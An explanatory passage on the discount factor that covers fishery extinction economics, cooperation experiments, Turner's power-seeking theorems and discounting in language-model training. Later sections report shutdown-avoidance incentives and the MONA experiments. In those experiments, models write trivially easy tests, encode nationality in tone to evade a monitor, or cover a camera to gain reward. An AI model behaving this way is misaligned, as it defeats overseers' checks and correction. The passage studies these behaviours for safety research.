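The largest catch the lake can sustain is 7.5 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500 tonnes. A less patient owner keeps fewer fish and ends up with smaller catches, because she values the extra fish she catches while shrinking the stock more than the later catches she gives up. Once her discount rate passes 3%, she catches every fish.

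Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, concluded that a single owner of a commercially valuable species may make the most profit by wiping it out. This applies to animals such as whales, which breed slowly compared with what money can earn elsewhere. Overfishing is usually blamed on competition, since another boat can catch any fish that one boat leaves behind, but this owner has no competitors. Nor does she need to be impatient about her own wellbeing, because γ here reflects only the interest rate. If whales multiply by 3% a year and a bank pays 5%, she makes more money by selling the whales and banking the proceeds.

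Besides a high discount rate, the conclusion requires that the last animals be worth the cost of catching them. If the lake's fish sell for 10 a tonne and catching a tonne costs 2,000/x when x tonnes remain, the cost reaches 10 when the stock is down to 200 tonnes. Even an owner with γ = 0, who cares only about this year, stops there. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, makes a related objection to a widely recognized article by Smith, which suggested that exterminating a slow-growing species could be best for society. Sinn shows that this result depends on special assumptions about harvesting that contradict a basic postulate of H. Scott Gordon, a pioneer of fishery economics. With Gordon's postulate restored and the rest of the model unchanged, even a very slow-growing species should survive.

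The initial size of the stock can matter too. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979) studies harvests whose net benefit does not rise in proportion to their size. It finds that when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the stock starts small. One explanation is that the owner of a depleted stock must give up catches for years to rebuild it, while the owner of a large stock already has a productive one and gains little by selling it all at once.

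Clark's owner also values animals only for their sale price. If she, or the government that regulates her, gets some reward each year from the existence of whales, killing the last one ends that reward forever, and the calculation should include the discounted value of the lost rewards.

### Cooperating with others

When two agents meet repeatedly, the discount factor also affects whether they can trust each other. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single game, a player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other player does.

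Now suppose they play round after round, and your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects forever. Write T for the temptation of 5, R for the 3 from joint cooperation, and P for the 1 from joint defection. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1−γ). Defecting now is worth T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and rearranging gives

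γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2

At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. At γ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8. Defecting gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is better when the later rounds together count for more than the first.

Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available here, so milder ones need more patience. If your partner forgives you after two rounds of defection, you lose 2γ + 2γ², and cooperation requires a γ of at least 0.618. If she forgives you after one round, no γ below 1 is high enough. But patience does not guarantee cooperation. If your partner always defects, your best reply is to always defect too, whatever your γ, so two very patient players can both keep defecting and earn only 1 each per round.

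### Experiments with another round

Experimenters can test this in a laboratory without knowing how patient people are. They decide at random after each round whether the game continues, so that the chance of another round plays the part of γ. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, did this with 198 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using a four-sided die. Excluding the first three games under each rule, in which players were still learning, students cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters.

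To test whether students cooperated more simply because the games were longer, Dal Bó had other students play a fixed number of rounds equal to the average length of the random games. When the chance of continuing was three quarters, which gives four rounds on average, 46% cooperated in the first round, compared with 35% in games of exactly four rounds. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated in the random games and 11% in the fixed games, where students knew that it was the last round and that nobody could punish them afterwards.

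He also used two slightly different sets of payoffs. In one game, joint cooperation paid 65 and joint defection 35. In the other, they paid 75 and 45. The temptation was 100 in both. The formula gives thresholds of 35/65, or about 0.54, and 25/55, or about 0.45, so a continuation chance of one half is too low to sustain cooperation in the first game but high enough in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. As the theory predicts, the second game had more cooperation, but even there, most rounds did not end in joint cooperation.

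Players seem to need practice before the future affects them much. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimated how many people would cooperate in the opening round at a low and a high chance of continuing:

| Games played so far, including this one | Chance of 10.5% | Chance of 89.5% |
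|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 81% |

This helps explain why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only weak effects. Their participants played one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, reports an experiment in which each person played between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience whenever the chance of another round was too small to support it.

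Passing the threshold is still not enough to make most people cooperate. In the combined data, by the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round where the threshold was passed, compared with 14% where it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that players worry about cooperating with someone who defects. The threshold does not account for this risk, because it is calculated as if the partner starts by cooperating.

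Suppose you think your partner is equally likely to cooperate until you defect or to defect from the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating until she defects is better than always defecting only if γ is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 if you were sure she would cooperate until you defected. At γ = 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile if you think there is at least a 20% chance she will cooperate too, and at γ = 0.9 a 6% chance is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where cooperating is worthwhile even for a player who is unsure whether their partner will cooperate.

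These experiments vary the risk that a game will end, and they last about an hour, so we can learn little from them about how people weigh next year against today. They do support the claim that people restrain themselves more when future rounds count for more.

### Keeping options open

A patient agent may also give up something now to have more choices later. Turner and colleagues asked how often this is best when we know what the agent can do but not what it is rewarded for.

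Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads straight into a room the agent can never leave. The right door leads into a hallway n steps long, with three such rooms at the end. Each room and each step of the hallway has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

To compare the doors, multiply each return by 1−γ, so that a reward of 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6. The left door is then worth its room's reward, a. The right door is worth a weighted average of the hallway's rewards, with total weight 1−γⁿ, and the best room's reward, with weight γⁿ. An average hallway reward is 1/2, and the best of three random rewards is 3/4 on average. Since a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below some number x in that range is x itself. The right door is therefore best with probability

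(1−γⁿ) × 1/2 + γⁿ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γⁿ/4

| γ | Hallway of 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

At γ = 0, only the next step matters, so neither door has an advantage. As γ approaches 1, only the rooms matter, and three of the four are on the right. An impatient agent ignores the extra rooms unless they are close.

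If the hallway's rewards are always 0, going to the extra rooms delays the agent's rewards, and the right door is best with probability 3γⁿ/4. It is then best for most reward functions only if γⁿ is above 2/3, which requires a γ above 0.667 for a hallway of one step, 0.960 for ten steps and 0.996 for a hundred.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the return an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. They exclude the state's own reward, which the agent can no longer change, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, the left room has a power of 1/2, and the last step of the hallway has a power of 3/4. Each step further back multiplies the power's difference from 1/2 by γ, so distant choices add little power for an impatient agent.

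A revised version of the work, published in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, no longer needs random rewards. If an arrangement of rewards makes the left room best in the long run, swapping that room's reward with the reward of a room on the right makes the right door best. Each arrangement that favors the left door can therefore be paired with a different one that favors the right. So at least half of the arrangements that favor one door over the other favor the right, whatever set of rewards we start with.

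The theorem has two forms, depending on γ. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, the end states reachable through one action need only include a copy of those reachable through the other. For a discounting agent, the copy must also preserve the paths to those states, including their timing. The two doors don't meet this condition, because one leads straight to a room and the other to a hallway. If the left door also opened onto a hallway of n steps, with one room at the end, the right door would be best for at least half of the arrangements at every γ. For γ close to 1 but without such symmetry, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

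The result also applies to switching an agent off. In a small grid from a well-known textbook, a long-run optimal agent avoids one particular end state under 10 out of 11 reward functions, because it could stay in any of ten other states instead. If that end state represents shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions. The same theory implies that such an agent tends not to break a vase in the room it is crossing, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. But the agent doesn't value options for their own sake, since it gives up two of the three rooms when it chooses one.

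The discount factor γ also determines how much reward the agent would give up to stay on. Suppose it earns 1 per step and will be switched off in 100 steps unless it acts now to prevent this. Preventing the shutdown is worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ), which is about 37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0003 at γ = 0.9. A low γ removes most of the incentive to resist a distant shutdown, which is one reason designers might want to train with one. But it also removes most of the incentive to avoid distant harm, because the same weights discount both.

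### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems describe optimal behavior, and an actual system may not behave optimally. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post by Turner, lists the assumptions behind one version: the agent is optimal and infinitely farsighted, and its environment is finite and fully observable. Real tasks rarely fit these assumptions. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

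An optimal agent does not always move toward the state with the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is better for two thirds of reward functions. Turner originally claimed that optimal policies tend to seek power without exception, but withdrew the claim after other researchers pointed out the mistake.

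A further problem is that a claim about "most reward functions" counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. A designer who wants a machine to stop when told to can reward it for stopping, and that goal may be easy to choose even if it is rare among all possible goals. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad forms of power-seeking. Their theorem cannot show how hard this is, because it does not address which rewards people are likely to write down. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines what can be learned from such theorems about whether artificial intelligence may soon threaten humanity's existence.

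In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post presenting the work. There he called his result correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat reward as the goal an agent pursues, but in training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's behavior, and the resulting agent may not try to maximize it. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. For learned policies, the γ in the formula is a setting of the training process, and the trained agent may weigh the future differently.

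## What does the discount factor do when a machine is trained?

Economists treat γ as a fact about a person and try to measure it from her choices. Engineers usually treat it as a setting they can change if a program learns badly. Rawat describes a broader difference between the fields. Economists put most of their effort into estimating what people want and how their world works, and the best policy follows from those estimates. Engineers typically take the objective as given and look for ways to compute a good policy.

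An engineer may therefore use one discount factor to train a program and another to judge it. For example, researchers commonly train programs to play Atari games with γ = 0.99 but compare them by their undiscounted scores. This would be a mistake if the program had exact information about how its actions affect the future, because training would give too little weight to later rewards that count in full in the score. But a learning program has to estimate those effects from limited data.

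### Why a shorter horizon can give a better policy

Suppose an agent chooses once between two buttons. The left button gives an immediate reward of 1, and the right one gives none. Either button then leads to a good room, which gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever, or to an empty room, which gives none. We judge the choice with γ = 0.99, so the good room is worth 9.9. The agent doesn't know how likely each button is to lead to the good room, so it first tries both several times and uses the observed frequencies as its model.

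If both buttons lead to the good room half the time, the left one is better by 1, its immediate reward. But after 20 tries of each, the right button may look better by luck. If it has led to the good room at least three more times than the left one, an agent that plans with γ = 0.99 will choose it, because 3/20 of 9.9 is about 1.5, which is more than 1. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 will choose the left button whatever happened in those tries, because it values the good room at only 0.9.

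Now suppose the right button leads to the good room 70% of the time, which makes the right button better by 0.98. The agent with γ = 0.9 still chooses the left button, and no amount of data will change its choice.

| | Wrong choices, γ = 0.9 | Wrong choices, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, 20 tries each | 0% | 21% |
| Equal chances, 200 tries each | 0% | 2% |
| Right button better, 20 tries each | 100% | 31% |
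| Right button better, 200 tries each | 100% | 2% |

Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues explained this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their agent estimates a model from n samples of each action in each state and plans with a discount factor γ. They judge its policy by a higher factor, γ_eval, and prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the weight that the planner leaves out:

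Rmax × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)]

The second term comes from errors in the model and is proportional to Rmax/((1−γ)²√n), apart from a logarithmic factor. If γ_eval is 0.99, planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 raises the first term from 0 to 90 Rmax but divides the second by at least 100. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best planning factor should rise towards γ_eval as n grows. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions.

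The logarithmic factor depends on how many policies could be best for the given rewards under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The number can only grow as γ rises. In the workshop, repairing a worn machine earns 35 less than running it, and a good machine earns at most 5 a day extra. Repairing can therefore be the best policy only if 5γ/(1−γ) is at least 35, which means γ must be at least 0.875. A planner with γ = 0.8 rules out repairs before seeing any data. This keeps it from being misled by a few lucky repairs, but also from learning that repairs are worthwhile.

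*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Amit, Meir and Ciosek, shows how the same protection works in programs that learn values without building a model. After moving from state s to state s′, the program adjusts V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces this target by 0.09V(s′), so the program learns as if it had kept the higher factor and added a pull towards smaller values. Statisticians call this regularization and use it to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. The paper proves that the equivalence is exact for several learning methods. In its experiments, the benefit depended strongly on how much data the program had, how the data were spread over the states, and how quickly the agent's past states stopped affecting where it was likely to be.

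Random rewards are another source of error. Suppose one action brings a single extra reward of 1 after some delay, and the reward at every step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99. To detect the extra reward, an agent needs enough runs of each action for the expected difference between their average returns to be twice its standard error.

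| Delay of the extra reward | Runs needed, γ = 0.9 | Runs needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42 | 402 |
| 5 steps | 121 | 445 |
| 20 steps | 2,850 | 601 |
| 50 steps | 1.6 million | 1,100 |

With the lower factor, the agent needs fewer runs if the extra reward arrives within 11 steps and more if it arrives later. If the reward arrives after 50 steps, an agent with the lower factor will in practice never detect it.

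### Training language models

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for this kind of training use γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The return is finite without discounting because every answer ends, at the latest when it reaches a length limit.

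Setting γ = 1 also gives every token in a correct answer the same return, however long the answer is. With a lower γ, the first token of a correct T-token answer has a return of γ^(T−1). For 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.37 if γ is 0.999 but only 0.00004 if γ is 0.99. A γ of 0.99 would suit many robots and games, but here it would leave the first token with almost none of the reward for a correct answer.

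A single training run can also use different discount factors for different rewards. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct answers and penalized for repeating itself. A low discount factor worked better for the penalty because it concentrated the penalty on tokens near the repetition. But a low factor on the correctness reward hurt performance. The model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that did not seem to lead immediately to the answer, as expected if later success counted for little.

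Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied discounting as regularization in traditional reinforcement learning but have not yet applied it systematically to language models. Interest has mostly been in a simpler effect, that a γ below 1 rewards shorter answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that reasoning models may need this, since some write long answers even to "What is 2+3?" It suggests training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction, ranging from "Work as quickly as possible" to "Take as much time as needed".

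### Discounting to shorten reasoning

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues test whether a model can reason more briefly without losing accuracy. If p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average number of steps in a successful attempt, then for γ close to 1 the discounted return is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, length only breaks ties between equally successful policies, as under Blackwell optimality. How close depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in 200 tokens and another succeeds 91% of the time in 300. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 90/91, so γ must be above about 0.99989.

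The training reward is γ^K times the correctness reward, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, plus an undiscounted reward for correct formatting. Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy by 0.5% to 1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized rapid changes to the model, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Since discounted training produces shorter answers, they had those models generate more answers where necessary, so that training with and without discounting used a similar amount of text.

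The results include these models and tests:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

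Answers became 13% to 43% shorter in all of Ayoub and colleagues' comparisons, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The gain on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, because the contest has only 30 problems and the gain is fewer than two of them. They chose each γ to give the shortest answers among runs that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a good γ existed for these models, but they don't show that every γ below 1 is harmless. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could reduce its accuracy.

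An engineer could instead subtract a small penalty for every token. If the penalty is 0.001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model would score higher, about 0, by giving up at once. With γ = 0.999, the same answer is still worth about 0.22. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reason for preferring discounting, although it notes that both methods have limitations. When an answer of L tokens is short enough that the total penalty is small, the two methods give it nearly the same score, because γ^L is close to 1 − (1−γ)L.

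*SHAPE* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into segments and gives each a discount factor γ, which falls linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum as segments get longer. The penalty for a segment is roughly (1−γ) times the potential, a score the method assigns to the reasoning so far. With a potential of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is about 0.04.

### Does the trained system discount as its trainers did?

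Because γ is a setting of the training process, the trained system need not contain it anywhere. A robot trained with γ = 0.9 may learn to take the short path through a maze, but we can't tell from this whether it generally prefers earlier rewards, because it may have learned only a habit that worked in mazes.

A short-sighted objective can also produce far-sighted behavior. Language models first learn to predict the next token, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The people who wrote their training text planned ahead, and a model has to reproduce some of that planning to predict the text well.

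The discount factor in later training, γ = 1, applies only to the tokens of one answer. A grade counts the same whether it arrives after 100 tokens or 1,000, but this implies nothing about whether the model should prefer $1,000 today to $2,000 in two years. If a model has a consistent preference about that, the preference must have come from somewhere else, such as the text the model learned from or the answers its trainers rewarded.

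### Asking language models about money and time

Researchers have tried to measure such preferences by giving language models the kind of choices economists give people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. If that amount is $2,000 at 24 months, for example, the weight at 24 months is 0.5. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved as model size increased, while the exponential fit got worse.

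Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a discount curve alone doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.5 per month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of about 0.03, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives it about 0.55. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

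Studies disagree about how patient language models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) collected 100 answers to each of 217 questions, with delays from a month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and found the opposite. They estimated a k below 0.005 per day for the models they tested, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those values, a reward 100 days away has a weight of at least 0.67 for the models and about 0.43 for people. The two studies used different models, questions and delays, so both may be right about what they measured, but in that case neither has found a general level of patience for language models.

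Small changes in how a model is questioned can change its answers. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that an earlier GPT model was more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future less strongly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favor the present more but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show even the basic pattern expected, which is to choose the later payment more often as it grows and less often as its delay grows.

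Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the earlier payment could meet. When there was a deadline, their main test model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, still chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered coherently at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

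Even a consistent answer from a language model would be hard to interpret. People's choices about money partly reflect interest rates, and a language model can't spend the money. It may be predicting what a typical person would choose. Halevy's experiments tested whether students would later abandon a plan, but a model's choices in a single conversation don't show whether it would do so.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the Qwen model's choices by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one of its middle layers while it was answering. This raised the odds of a long-term choice by a factor of about 3.4, though a stronger version of the pattern made the model's writing worse. The shift required no further training, so a model's apparent patience can change while the γ it trained with stays the same.

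### Short-sighted training as a safety measure

Engineers may also shorten a program's horizon because they don't trust its rewards. A program is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as tampering with a test and then getting a good score on it. Ordinary training encourages the tampering because it leads to a reward later.

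Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that encouragement. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It trains each action to maximize

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. This is training with γ = 0, so the rewards that later follow an action have no effect on how the program learns to choose it. The program can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

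Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better, unseen tests. With MONA, the second reward no longer reinforced the test-writing step. The model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

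In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications. This change did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

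In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 per step, so it could get more reward by taking a few extra steps to cover the camera and then pushing in two blocks. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but those trained with MONA didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

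Jiang and colleagues used a short horizon to compensate for scarce data, so the planner could lengthen its horizon as it learned more. MONA instead uses a short horizon to deal with wrong rewards, which more data won't correct.

Designers can also train an agent by giving full weight to rewards in the next M steps and none to later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, so a reward of 1,000 still counts for about 5, whereas a ten-step cutoff removes it completely. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a limit of several steps can let distant rewards affect training indirectly, because the rewards within the limit depend on the agent's next few actions, which it chooses by looking further ahead.

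MONA may sacrifice some performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which in a 2016 match made a brilliant move that expert observers at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss of performance too great for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually still detect, and recommended better monitoring first.

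The approval must also not depend on what happens after an action. In a version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the rewritten applications. The first model again learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone, because this improved the second model's decisions and so raised the first model's approval. If an overseer relies entirely on outcomes, the model has the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

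MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could look at the tests and write a program that prints the expected answers. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be. Designers therefore need steps small enough for someone to evaluate reliably, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that is for a system much more capable than people. They also acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacking, and that a model that acquired long-term goals in some other way may still pursue them.
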